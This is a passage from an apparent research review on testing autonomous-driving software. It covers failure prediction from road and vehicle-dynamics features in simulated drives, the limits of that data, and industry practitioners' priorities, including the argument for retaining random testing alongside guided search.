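If testers knew which features of a test lead to failure, they could concentrate the search on those. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*. They used instance space analysis, which maps tests by their measurable features to show where failures cluster. Their data came from 6,122 simulated drives, and the car left its lane in half of them. The features described both the road, such as its curvature, and the drive, such as the car's speed and steering.

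Classifiers that used features of both the road and the drive predicted failures better than classifiers that used only one kind. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues propose using such predictions to choose tests without running them, but for a new road, a tester has only the road features until the car has driven it. The combined classifier could be more useful for retesting, if recordings of an old version of the software help to predict where the new version will fail.

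The data also limit what we can conclude about the classifiers. Three guided generators created all the roads, so the classifiers learned to tell failures from passes only among roads that were already difficult. Half of the tests were failures, so false alarms look like less of a problem than they would for a system that fails once in a thousand drives.

### What industry wants from testing

There is little public evidence about which of these methods companies use routinely. The work on ACAS X and the work with IEE and BMW were individual projects.

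In the review by Song and colleagues, 21 practitioners at one car maker gave their highest ratings to two questions about end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate modules. The questions were how this design changes the approach to testing and how to argue that the testing is complete.

Song and colleagues selected 17 relevant papers from nearly 1,400. Sixteen were about generating dangerous scenarios; eight of these used search or constraints, and four, including MORLOT, used reinforcement learning. Only one paper addressed completeness. The practitioners did see a use for Yousefizadeh and colleagues' CoCoMagic, which searches for differences between two versions of a driving system, because they need to check that an update hasn't made the car worse.

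Little work has been done on completeness, which is a reason to keep some random testing even where guided search finds far more failures. Random tests drawn from a realistic model of traffic can at least put an upper limit on the failure rate.
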